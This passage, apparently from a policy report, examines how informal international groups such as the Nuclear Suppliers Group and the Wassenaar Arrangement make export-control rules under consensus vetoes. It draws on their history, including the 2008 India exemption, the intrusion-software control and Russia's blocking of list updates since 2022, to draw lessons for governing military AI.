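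Britain would be a useful comparison because its government can usually ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons objects, so a British preference for voluntary rules would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of ratification. Changes over time within one country would also help. If a government working on the same problem switched to informal agreements after losing its majority, that would support Roger's account, whereas a switch when the technology began changing faster and nothing had changed at home would support Vabulas and Snidal's. Negotiating records would help too, because officials who choose an informal text often tell their own ministers why.

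Why states choose an informal group affects how much to expect from it. If they choose the form because it suits the task, the spread of such groups is mildly good news. If they choose it to avoid a vote at home, the group may be badly suited to its task, so its existence is not evidence that it can do the job.

### Deciding together without delegating

Neither explanation accounts for how a body with no legal powers makes decisions. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of authority that people often confuse. Delegation means handing tasks to an international agent such as a secretariat. Pooling means making decisions collectively, and how much states pool depends on whether they keep or give up the national veto.

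Snidal and Vabulas build on the same distinction in *Soft Pooling* (2024), their chapter in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, edited by Abbott and Biersteker. When states pool their authority in the hard sense, a member can lose a vote and still have a duty to comply. In soft pooling, members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They publish the decision as a declaration or memorandum, which binds them politically but not legally, and a rotating chair handles the administration. The decision carries weight because every government has publicly agreed to it.

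This is why size matters so much under a consensus rule. Suppose each member independently has a 2% chance of blocking a proposal. The chance that nobody blocks it in a group of *n* members is then 0.98 to the power *n*. The table shows this chance for groups of 10, 42 (the membership of Wassenaar) and 128 (the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons), with two other blocking rates for comparison.

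| Chance that each member blocks | 10 members | 42 members | 128 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 81% | 53% |
| 2% | 82% | 43% | 8% |
| 5% | 60% | 12% | 0.1% |

If every state has the same independent 2% chance of vetoing a proposal, the proposal would very likely pass among ten states but almost certainly fail among 128. The argument for small groups is strong if vetoes work roughly this way, but the assumption of independence is wrong in several ways.

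Allies tend to object to the same things. If all 128 states blocked the same 2% of proposals, a group of any size would reach consensus 98% of the time. A government that dislikes a text can keep quiet if it expects Russia to block it, and one that is alone in objecting may give way to avoid blame. Chairs also rewrite or withdraw texts they expect to fail, so many disagreements lead to weak wording rather than a veto. Rivalry can have the opposite effect, when one state objects to a text because it suits its rival.

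States also differ in how likely they are to block. If one determined opponent blocks 60% of proposals on a subject and every other member blocks 0.1%, a group of ten that includes the opponent reaches consensus about 40% of the time, and a group of 128 that includes it about 35%. Leaving out 118 cooperative states therefore achieves little. Leaving out the opponent would raise the smaller group's chance to about 99%, but for military AI the opponent may be one of the states whose weapons the rule is meant to cover.

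A non-binding text can save years because legislatures do not have to ratify it. Governments may also be less likely to object to it because they are promising less. But if the text is adopted by consensus, any participating state can still block it. Choosing a non-binding text would not have helped much in Geneva in November, where Russia objected even to a mandate for negotiations, before any legislature was involved.

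An informal group could adopt majority voting, but a member that lost could ignore the result, so voting would be of little use unless the others were willing to act without that member. Letting states opt in is more practical. No state can veto a Proliferation Security Initiative exercise that other governments have decided to join, for example, but those governments have no group decision to hold a reluctant state to.

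## Did outsiders accept the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group writes export rules that affect many countries outside it, so it is a good test of whether a small informal body can win legitimacy. Outsiders' voluntary responses are better evidence of this than their compliance, because a government that needs reactor fuel will meet the suppliers' conditions whether or not it thinks they had any right to set them. Voluntary responses include copying the rules into national law, endorsing them in wider bodies and objecting to them.

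### How the group works

The group's 48 member governments follow two sets of guidelines, which they describe in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Part 1 covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. Members call its list the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Part 2 covers dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a country build a bomb.

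Under the main condition in Part 1, a country that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state can buy Trigger List items only if it accepts full-scope safeguards. These cover all its nuclear activities, not just the imported item.

Member governments, not the group, decide on individual sales. An exporter asks its own government for a licence, and that government applies the guidelines through national law. If it refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the other members, who have agreed not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. This makes it harder for a buyer to go from one supplier to the next until one agrees.

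Members adopt the guidelines by consensus and hold a plenary once a year under a rotating chair. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website.

The IAEA publishes the group's guidelines as information circulars. This makes them look more official than they are, because the agency circulates them at the group's request and its own, much larger membership never voted on them. According to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), members publish changes to the lists every year and send the IAEA a consolidated version every three years. In 2025 they changed the temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, machines that chill gas by expanding it. A government can tell whether an exporter has broken a rule this specific.

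### The first agreement and the long pause

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device it had built with Canadian and American technology. The NPT already required its parties to put safeguards on exports of specially designed nuclear equipment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen states had been meeting in Vienna since 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. This Zangger Committee worked out which equipment the treaty covered. However, France, India and Pakistan had not joined the treaty, and West Germany had not yet ratified it.

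The United States therefore proposed separate talks among suppliers, whether or not they belonged to the treaty. It kept the group small to improve the chances of agreement, inviting only Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) used British and American archives to reconstruct what followed. The seven governments met in London in 1975 and had agreed on most of a text by the end of November. Buyers would have to promise to protect the goods physically and not use them for explosives, and to give assurances about passing them on. Suppliers would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce the material for a bomb.

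The group's seven governments could not agree on full-scope safeguards. France had ruled them out before the first meeting, partly because it objected to linking export policy to a treaty it considered discriminatory. British officials thought four of the seven were in favour and two more would follow if France agreed. A single member could therefore block the group's most important proposal even when it had only seven members.

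The group grew to fifteen members by early 1978. It considered inviting Australia, which could supply uranium, but decided against it because it would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. Members also discussed admitting developing countries that bought nuclear goods, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. They had hoped to keep their work secret, but leaks to the press helped persuade them to publish the guidelines in February 1978.

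By then the full group had stopped meeting, after a last session in September 1977. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, but Stewart gives two main reasons why the meetings stopped. France's refusal had left the central question unresolved, and the new Carter administration cared mostly about stopping reprocessing, which it preferred to discuss in the wider International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. French officials also argued that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. This may have been partly an excuse, since France had its own reasons to avoid more talks about safeguards. But the resentment was real enough that other governments took the argument seriously, so the group's poor standing with outsiders probably helped to keep it from meeting.

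The pause had consequences. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inverters also have many ordinary uses, so they were not on the Trigger List. In October 1978 British ministers decided to control their export and began asking other governments, one by one, to do the same, but Pakistan had working centrifuges that year.

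Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated these controls if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but the archives show that Britain had its first information while the group was still active, and that it was wary of approaching the Soviet Union in case Moscow used the matter to draw Pakistan closer. Including a rival made the group's rules apply more widely, but it also made members less willing to share what they knew.

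In 1981 Britain took a proposal to control centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee. British officials gave legitimacy as one reason. The committee had more members than the Nuclear Suppliers Group and drew its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so developing countries were less likely to attack it as a club of nuclear "haves". But the committee could only interpret the treaty's words about specially designed equipment, and the resulting controls were limited.

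### The revival after Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member that had bought dual-use goods the guidelines did not cover. The suppliers had met again in The Hague that March, and a working group then met four times in nine months. In April 1992 the members adopted the dual-use list and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

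The group's form had not changed since 1977, so it cannot explain why members now agreed so quickly. France had changed its position and was about to join the NPT, and several other suppliers, including the United States and Germany, had already adopted full-scope safeguards on their own. Iraq made the issue urgent. Carlton Thorne, an American official who chaired the working group, said the dual-use problem was already familiar and that the war gave the initiative the support it needed. As in the Geneva talks, the outcome depended mostly on whether the main powers wanted the rule.

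Outsiders had also asked for part of this package. At the NPT's 1990 review conference, the committee responsible for export questions recommended that suppliers require full-scope safeguards. The 1995 conference, which extended the treaty indefinitely, endorsed the requirement. Of all the group's rules, this one has the best claim to general acceptance, because the treaty's much larger membership supported it both before and after the suppliers adopted it.

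### The exemption for India

In 2008 the members waived that rule for India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation. India has never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2005 the United States agreed to resume civil nuclear cooperation with India, and it then asked the other suppliers for an exemption. Several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had reservations, and a first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. In September all 45 members accepted a policy statement that allowed nuclear exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities.

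In return, India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and accepted IAEA safeguards at the civilian ones. It also promised to follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters could reasonably argue that this was better than leaving India with no obligations. But more than 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, partly in exchange for access to peaceful technology, and India got much of that access while keeping its weapons. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, accused the United States of having "arm-twisted" other members.

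Any one of the 45 members could have blocked the exemption, but the doubters eventually gave way. This suggests that a veto does little to protect a rule when the most powerful member wants an exception and no other member wants to refuse alone.

India had less success when it applied to join the group in May 2016. Pakistan applied a few days later. At the plenary in Seoul, China tried to block any discussion of India's case, according to The Hindu, while Brazil and Turkey wanted the group to agree on criteria for such applicants first. The Express Tribune's *India blames China for stalled NSG membership* (2016) reported that India blamed China for the outcome. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, instead says the two countries were refused because neither belongs to the NPT.

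Principle and politics each partly explain why India has not been admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's membership criteria include belonging to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but members only have to consider the criteria and may weigh them as they like. Some governments objected to India's membership on principle. However, several governments with similar objections had given way in 2008, when the group allowed nuclear trade with India, and China was the one member with the weight to hold out against the United States. Outsiders have good reason to see both decisions as political, since the group accepted India's absence from the NPT for trade but not for membership.

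India's bid to join the group was still undecided in 2026. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the 2019 plenary again made no decision and repeated, almost unchanged, a statement that it had discussed countries outside the NPT. In June 2026 Slovakia was still promising a "constructive approach" to the bid, according to Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026). The group has not admitted a new member since Serbia in 2013.

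### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan never received an exemption, but it has obtained reactors from China. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, and had agreed to build another. Those two caused little dispute because the 1992 decision on full-scope safeguards let members honour existing contracts. China then built two more at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi, and construction of a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

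Chinese officials argued that later reactor sales to Pakistan followed from an agreement made before China joined the group, and pointed out that the reactors are under IAEA safeguards. The United States disagreed because Pakistan does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The group has no procedure for settling such a dispute, because each member interprets the guidelines for itself. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the country's nuclear export controls as stringent in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010).

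China defended its sales by claiming an exception for old contracts and never openly rejected the rule, so the norm survived by the test in the first section. But it survived only weakly, because such an exception can cover almost anything if the exporter alone decides its scope. The United States was also in a poor position to complain after obtaining an exemption for India.

### After the Cape Town plenary

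South Africa hosted the group's 34th plenary in Cape Town in July 2025, fifty years after the first meetings. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, is four paragraphs long. It reports that members reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and "exchanged perspectives" on world politics. It names no country of concern, whereas in 2019 members had discussed North Korea by name. It also omits the usual line about countries outside the NPT. Members may have stopped discussing India's application, or they may no longer have been able to agree on how to describe the discussion.

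The group's technical work has continued during the war between Russia and Ukraine, both of which are members. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), a speech to the NPT review conference in May 2026, reports that members changed the control lists after each of the last three plenaries. They also finished a five-year review of the rules on enrichment technology and left them unchanged. The group decides by consensus, so Russia, Ukraine or the United States could have blocked the list changes.

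The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did worse than the Suppliers Group at producing agreement. Its May 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*), the third in a row to fail (Sethi and Samudra 2026, *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the treaty, because technical details such as the temperature of a turboexpander are easier to agree on than disarmament or Iran.

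### The suppliers' cartel

Many developing countries have complained since the 1970s that the group is a cartel. The NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and sets conditions that its parties accepted when they joined. The suppliers then added more conditions in private meetings. Tropepi acknowledged in a speech that the treaty's clause on exports does not cover technology, such as reactor designs, or dual-use equipment. The group's guidelines cover both. A country that joined the treaty in 1970 faces restrictions that it never agreed to and had no chance to vote on.

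The group acknowledges these concerns in the IAEA circular. It answers that its guidelines are public, that changes to them appear on its website and in IAEA circulars, and that its meetings are confidential so that members can speak frankly. This is only a partial answer, because a buyer can read the rules but cannot find out what members said about its own application or why a member proposed a change.

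The group is less like a cartel than its critics suggest, because most members are also large importers of nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as anyone else when they buy. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states are an exception, since they are exempt from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. One of Britain's aims in the 1975 talks was a text that did not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state.

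The group also maintains that members have refused exports to few NPT countries, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If true, this would answer much of the complaint about access, but refusal notifications are confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

The group began serious outreach after the 1995 NPT conference asked for more openness. It held public seminars in 1997 and 1999, opened a website in 2002 and met African governments during the Cape Town plenary. Outsiders can ask questions at these events but do not take part in the group's decisions. Membership has broadened to include Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Mexico and China, although South Africa is still the only African member.

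### Adoption by outsiders

Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates are not members but have formally declared that they follow the guidelines. These declarations are weaker evidence of legitimacy than they seem, because the group counts earlier adherence in an applicant's favour and nobody checks whether the country complies. India made its declaration on 9 May 2016, a day before the date on its application to join, and Pakistan made its declaration at about the time it applied.

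Namibia declared adherence to the group's rules in 2016 and decided in August 2025 to apply for membership, according to Lokmat Times' *Namibia moves to join Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). It is a large uranium producer, and the group's founders had preferred not to invite producers from its region. A government that thought the group had no right to exist would be unlikely to apply, though Namibia may simply want a say in rules that affect its exports.

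Wider institutions have also used the group's work. The 2010 NPT review conference encouraged all parties to draw on "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when writing their export controls. The group takes this as support for its own guidelines. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to control exports of goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but has not obliged them to adopt the group's lists.

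The Council went further with North Korea, banning the supply of everything on the group's lists. This was a clear case of hardening, because it turned voluntary lists into binding law for every UN member. It is less convincing as proof that outsiders consented, because most countries had no more say over the sanctions than over the original lists. The Council has fifteen members, and its five permanent members all belong to the suppliers' group.

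The evidence suggests that many outsiders accept the guidelines as a useful technical standard without accepting that the suppliers were entitled to write them alone. That has been enough for the control lists to spread, but the group still faced accusations of double standards after 2008, when it made an exception to the rule that outsiders had most clearly endorsed.

### Whether the rules slowed proliferation

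The suppliers' best defence would be that the rules prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but their effect is hard to measure. Few countries have tried to build a bomb since 1975. Over the same years the NPT gained members, inspections became stricter and the United States put pressure on individual governments. Any of these could explain a fall in proliferation, and there is little evidence of sales that never took place.

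Pakistan and Iraq both turned to dual-use goods when the guidelines did not cover them, which suggests that the controls on specially designed equipment were inconvenient enough to avoid, but also that a determined buyer could work around them. France's cancellation of a reprocessing plant for Pakistan in 1977 is weak evidence that the guidelines succeeded, because it owed more to American pressure on France than to the guidelines, which asked only for restraint.

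The effect on legitimate trade is just as uncertain. In 1978 a British trade official worried that controlling inverters would hurt ordinary exports, but accepted the controls on the assumption that the government would refuse licences only where the goods were likely to end up in centrifuges. To protect ordinary exports, the group still tries to write its dual-use entries narrowly. Without public figures on refusals and delays, neither the group's assurances nor the complaints of lost trade can be checked.

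### Inside and outside the wider treaty

*Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order* (Dee, 2024) classifies small groups by how they relate to larger institutions. Inside groups work within a larger body's negotiations. The Vienna Group of Ten, for example, wrote a paper for the NPT review process in 2024 that covered export controls among other subjects and, despite the group's name, listed eleven countries. Outside groups set up a separate forum, as the nuclear suppliers did. Groups can also move between the two. The Zangger Committee meets outside the NPT but regularly reports to its conferences, while a group of sixteen states that began inside the treaty in 2012 took its campaign outside and helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

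Dee concluded that small groups complement wider institutions when they bring their work back to those institutions, are open about what they do, and have members whom outsiders regard as representative. Inside groups mostly met these conditions. Outside groups, usually led by nuclear-weapon states, were more secretive and found it harder to win acceptance. The finding fits the history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group well, but it rests on interpretation of a selected set of groups. Some of the praise for the inside groups also came from interviews with their own diplomats.

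The two export-control groups make a useful comparison because their work overlaps so much.

| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 39 | 48 |
| Basis | Interprets a clause of the NPT | Agreement among suppliers |
| Scope | Nuclear material and equipment | Also technology and dual-use goods |
| Main condition of sale | Safeguards on the exported item | Safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities |
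| Relation to NPT conferences | Regular working papers | Presentations, statements and side events |

Dee recommends the Zangger Committee as a model. Its link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty let it show who had authorized it, but also kept it from controlling dual-use goods, as Britain found in 1981, and kept France away in the 1970s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was not tied to the treaty, so it could go further and include more of the countries that mattered. A group that wants both advantages could start outside the wider body and then ask it to endorse particular rules, which is roughly how full-scope safeguards gained acceptance between 1990 and 1995.

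The distinction between the two groups has also become less clear. In May 2026 they held a joint event at the NPT conference, for which the suppliers updated their public description of their group. Reporting back may help, but it has not ended the complaints, which are mainly about who makes the decisions.

### What carries over to military AI

The suppliers benefited from the nearly universal Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even countries that resented the group had agreed that nuclear weapons should not spread, and IAEA inspectors could check whether buyers kept their promises. Military AI has no such treaty or inspectorate. A small group writing safety norms could report to the Geneva talks or the General Assembly, but it could not present its rules as a way to keep promises that almost every country had already made.

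The suppliers also controlled scarce physical goods. Few countries could sell a reactor, so refusing a sale was effective, and officials could describe the goods precisely enough to list them. Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent, but they have many civilian uses. Software is easy to copy, and armed forces can build on models that anyone can download. A group that tried to deny military AI to others would have much less power than the nuclear suppliers, who still could not stop Pakistan from building nuclear weapons.

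Most of the norms that governments discuss for military AI concern their own conduct, such as testing a system before using it or checking the age of target data. States hardly need outsiders' permission to restrain themselves, so a group that only did this would avoid much of the criticism that the Nuclear Suppliers Group faced as a cartel. Its legitimacy would matter more if members presented their practices as a standard for everyone. They would have nothing to withhold from a country that ignored the standard, and governments whose people these weapons might be used against would want a say in what counts as safe.

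## What happened to the Wassenaar Arrangement when its members fell out?

Since 2022 Russia has used its veto to keep new technologies off the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms, and Western governments have controlled them under their own laws instead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has found it easier to change its lists, and went on doing so while two of its members were at war with each other. All of Wassenaar's 42 members except India also belong to the nuclear group.

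### From a Western embargo to a wider group

During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, where any member could veto another's sale of a listed item. Its 17 members closed it on 31 March 1994. They had no successor ready, so they kept applying the old lists through national law, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

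The founders of the new body wanted their former opponents to join. Russia and four Central European states entered the talks in September 1995, and that December 28 governments reached agreement in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The first plenary broke off in April 1996 because members could not reach consensus. It resumed in July with 33 founding members, who agreed on the Initial Elements, the political document that still governs the group.

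The Initial Elements make each member solely responsible for approving or refusing its own exports. With Russia as a member, hardly anyone would have accepted a veto over individual sales. Any member can still veto group decisions, including changes to the lists and the admission of new members.

China has never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), people in China see the group as hostile and humiliating, and it has spurred the country to develop its own defence technology. India joined in December 2017 with the support of Russia, the United States, France and Germany, according to Wikipedia's article *Wassenaar Arrangement*. India is still waiting to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although both groups consider whether an applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most obvious difference is that China has a veto in the Nuclear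 Suppliers Group but not in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### What members promise each other

The arrangement has two lists. One covers 22 categories of military goods, and the other covers dual-use goods and technologies, from special materials to aerospace, with shorter lists of sensitive items inside it. Members agree to control everything listed, but they have never all understood this commitment in quite the same way. Russia and Ukraine stated in a footnote to the Initial Elements that they view the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help them choose which goods to control. France shared this reservation until 2009.

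Technical experts review the lists each year, and the plenary adopts changes in December. No legislature has to ratify the changes, but they have no effect until they reach national law. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* found that new entries applied at once in Israel, a non-member whose law followed the lists as members updated them, but not in South Africa, a member whose law was tied to the 2010 version. EU countries need a new regulation. According to AEB's *Check your material master*, changes that the plenary agreed on 4 December 2025 reached the EU's list almost a year later, through a regulation published on 19 November 2026.

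Members also exchange confidential reports on what they sell and refuse to sell.

| Subject of the report | Timing |
|---|---|
| Deliveries of arms in eight categories, such as tanks, warships and missiles | Every six months |
| Refused licences for ordinary dual-use items | Totals, twice a year |
| Refused licences for sensitive dual-use items | Individually, within 60 days |
| Approved licences or transfers of sensitive items | Totals, twice a year |
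| Approval of a sensitive sale that another member refused in the past three years | Within 60 days |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is looser than the nuclear suppliers' system, because a member that approves a sale another has refused only has to inform the others afterwards.

The reports cover only exports to non-members. Ukraine is a member, so the arrangement does not require governments to report the weapons they have sent there since 2022. It also does not cover what Russia has bought from Iran and North Korea, because neither seller is a member. Members set out to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons, but their reporting rules do not cover most of the arms flowing into the largest war in Europe since 1945.

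### The control on intrusion software

After the 2011 uprisings, activists and journalists found that European companies had offered or sold surveillance tools to the governments of Egypt and Libya. Britain then proposed controlling what its officials called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment". Members adopted a version of the proposal on 3–4 December 2013, along with a control on systems for monitoring internet traffic.

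Omanovic (2013), in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*, welcomed the decision for the campaign group Privacy International and wrote that it was "now clear" that the British phrase had meant malware. Even campaigners who followed the subject therefore seem to have learned what the proposal covered only around the time members adopted it. Governments had motives besides human rights. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, relayed a Financial Times report that Western intelligence agencies worried about other states using such technology for espionage.

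The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts or alters data or makes the device run someone else's instructions. Members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. If they had controlled the software, anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might have needed a licence. Exporters could still sell the controlled items with a licence, as Pete Guest reported for the science news site SciDev.Net.

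Security researchers objected most to the part about technology because, applied literally, it discouraged the safer way of reporting a flaw, which is to tell the program's maker privately. Someone who finds a flaw usually has to show that an attacker could exploit it, and the demonstration often fits the definition, because it gets past a protection and makes the program run outside instructions. Explaining the demonstration privately to a foreign company was arguably an export that needed a licence, but publishing it for everyone, including attackers, needed none because the lists exempt information in the public domain.

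EU countries applied the entry from the end of 2014 without much public argument. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule for comment. It received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and never adopted the draft. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version was difficult to comply with.

American officials asked the other members to change the text, but failed at the December 2016 plenary. For the next round they brought in outside specialists, including Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's programme of paying people to report flaws. In December 2017 members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the wording on tools. The United States put its own version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after members adopted the original.

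Members could correct the software entry without a new ratification, as the theory of informal organizations would predict, but it still took four years because every government had to agree. They could have avoided most of the trouble by showing the draft to professional software testers. Officials had defined the software by what it does to a computer, and attackers and defenders do many of the same things to computers. The arrangement had no procedure for catching this problem before adoption. The correction began with a public consultation in one member state, under that state's own law.

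A group writing rules on military AI could make the same mistake. For example, restricting techniques for fooling image-recognition software would also restrict engineers testing whether an enemy could fool a targeting system. Governments have good reason to keep facts about their weapons secret, but that reason seldom applies to the wording of a general rule.

The entry has also done less than campaigners hoped against the companies that sell spyware. Internal emails that a hacker published in 2015 confirmed that the customers of Hacking Team, a company in Milan, included Sudan. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence the following year. Israel licensed sales of Pegasus, spyware that several governments then used against journalists. Members had agreed to require licences for such exports, but each government decides which ones to approve.

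### The plenaries since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both remained members after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could have blocked any decision to create one. In the month of the invasion, the EU banned exports to Russia of everything on the EU's dual-use list, much of which comes from the Wassenaar lists that Russia had helped to write.

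The chair's public statements give only faint signs of the dispute. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), from the first plenary after a three-year gap caused by the pandemic, uses the phrase "Work progressed" about updating the lists. The statements for the next three years instead use the phrase "were updated and improved".

The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest plenary statement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), mentions Russia and Ukraine only in the list of members. At that plenary, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that no longer had military significance. They scheduled the next plenary for December 2026, with South Korea as chair.

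The European Commission said in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) that the export-control groups had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult. The law firm Hogan Lovells went further in *EU updates dual-use control list*, writing that Russia had used its veto since 2022 to block updates to the Wassenaar lists.

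The members agreed on lasers and parachutes, so Russia has evidently not vetoed everything. Neither the Commission's memorandum nor the chair's statement identifies the proposals that failed. The best public evidence of what they were is what like-minded governments did on their own.

### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Members had always been free to control more than the lists require. Starting in 2023, several did, mostly for quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips.

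| In force or published | Government | New national controls |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computers and other emerging technologies |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| March 2024 | France | Quantum computers and chip technology |
| April 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum, chip and 3D-printing technology |
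| July 2024 | Canada | Quantum computers and advanced chips |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum, chip and 3D-printing technology |
| November 2025 | European Union | A common list for all 27 countries |

Commentators call the result "Wassenaar minus one". The American rule gave other governments a reason to join by letting companies export the newly listed items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

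Russia's veto explains only some of these measures. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* notes that the Netherlands restricted sales by ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, under American pressure over China. The United States would have wanted those restrictions whatever Russia did, and some members with large sales to China might have opposed adding the machines to the Wassenaar control list even if Russia had not.

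Separate national lists created problems inside the EU, whose countries share a single market. Hogan Lovells counted seven member countries with their own lists, which could differ in wording and coverage. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Global Sanctions, 2026) describes a partial remedy in EU law. The Commission publishes the national lists together, and a country can require a licence for items on another country's list. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed a fuller remedy, adding the blocked items to the common EU list.

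Legally, the Commission may update the EU list only to match treaties or commitments that member countries have accepted in the international export-control groups, and a proposal that Russia had blocked did not qualify. In May 2025 the EU countries told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement itself had not adopted them. The Commission treated this statement as sufficient. The countries' wording was a stretch, and it can hardly have been literally true of Cyprus, the only EU country outside the arrangement.

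The new controls took effect in November 2025 and are as exact as those the Wassenaar experts write. According to the Commission's slides, *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, one entry covers cooling systems for quantum computers that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. The EU reserves a range of entry numbers for each international group. The new items are numbered in the 500s, outside those ranges, because the controls did not come from any of the groups.

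The EU updated its list again in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the newest chipmaking process. These probably came from the extra commitments, since the chair's summary of the 2025 plenary does not mention them. The same update also includes ceramic composites, which match an entry that the plenary revised with Russia present.

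What the EU did counts as hardening, but of commitments that the informal group had failed to adopt.

### Failure or workaround

On one reading, the arrangement failed when its members needed it. They set it up partly to keep controls up to date with technology, but for several years they could not agree on controls for the technologies that most of them worried about. The earlier calculation about vetoes showed that one determined opponent can stop a group of 42 nearly as easily as a group of 128. The EU adopted its common list about two and a half years after Spain introduced its national controls.

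The replacement is also weaker than a Wassenaar entry would have been. If a member refuses to sell a quantum computer, the arrangement does not require it to tell the others, nor does it require another member that then makes the sale to report it. EU countries share their refusals with one another, but this sharing does not extend to Japan or South Korea. Members that have not adopted the new controls have made no commitments about these items.

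*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists the accusations against Russia as non-compliance, which seems the wrong category. The Initial Elements let any member withhold consent for any reason, so Russia could block much of the yearly review without breaking any rule. The arrangement has no remedy for this, and stricter detection of violations would not provide one.

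A more favourable reading is that much of the arrangement survived. Removing an entry takes consensus, just as adding one does, so Russia could not dismantle the existing lists. Members that wanted new controls adopted them nationally, without leaving the arrangement or seeking its approval. No member has withdrawn since 33 states founded it. Governments that had discussed the failed proposals in Vienna could also turn them into national entries with similar wording. Similarly, COCOM's lists stayed in use for more than two years after COCOM closed.

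The second reading is closer to the truth for export controls, but informality explains only part of the outcome. National discretion let members go around Russia, and a treaty could allow the same discretion, since many treaties set a minimum that parties may exceed. Informality mainly spared members from withdrawing from or renegotiating a legal text. The consensus rule caused the damage, but it also protected the old lists, including any mistakes in them. If members had discovered the flaw in the intrusion software entry in 2023 instead of 2015, one hostile government could have blocked the correction.

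The workaround also depended on the rules being export controls. The United States, Japan and the EU can deny Russia and China their own chipmaking equipment without anyone else's consent, but they have no similar way to make Russia test its autonomous weapons or keep AI out of its nuclear command system.

### What outsiders can check

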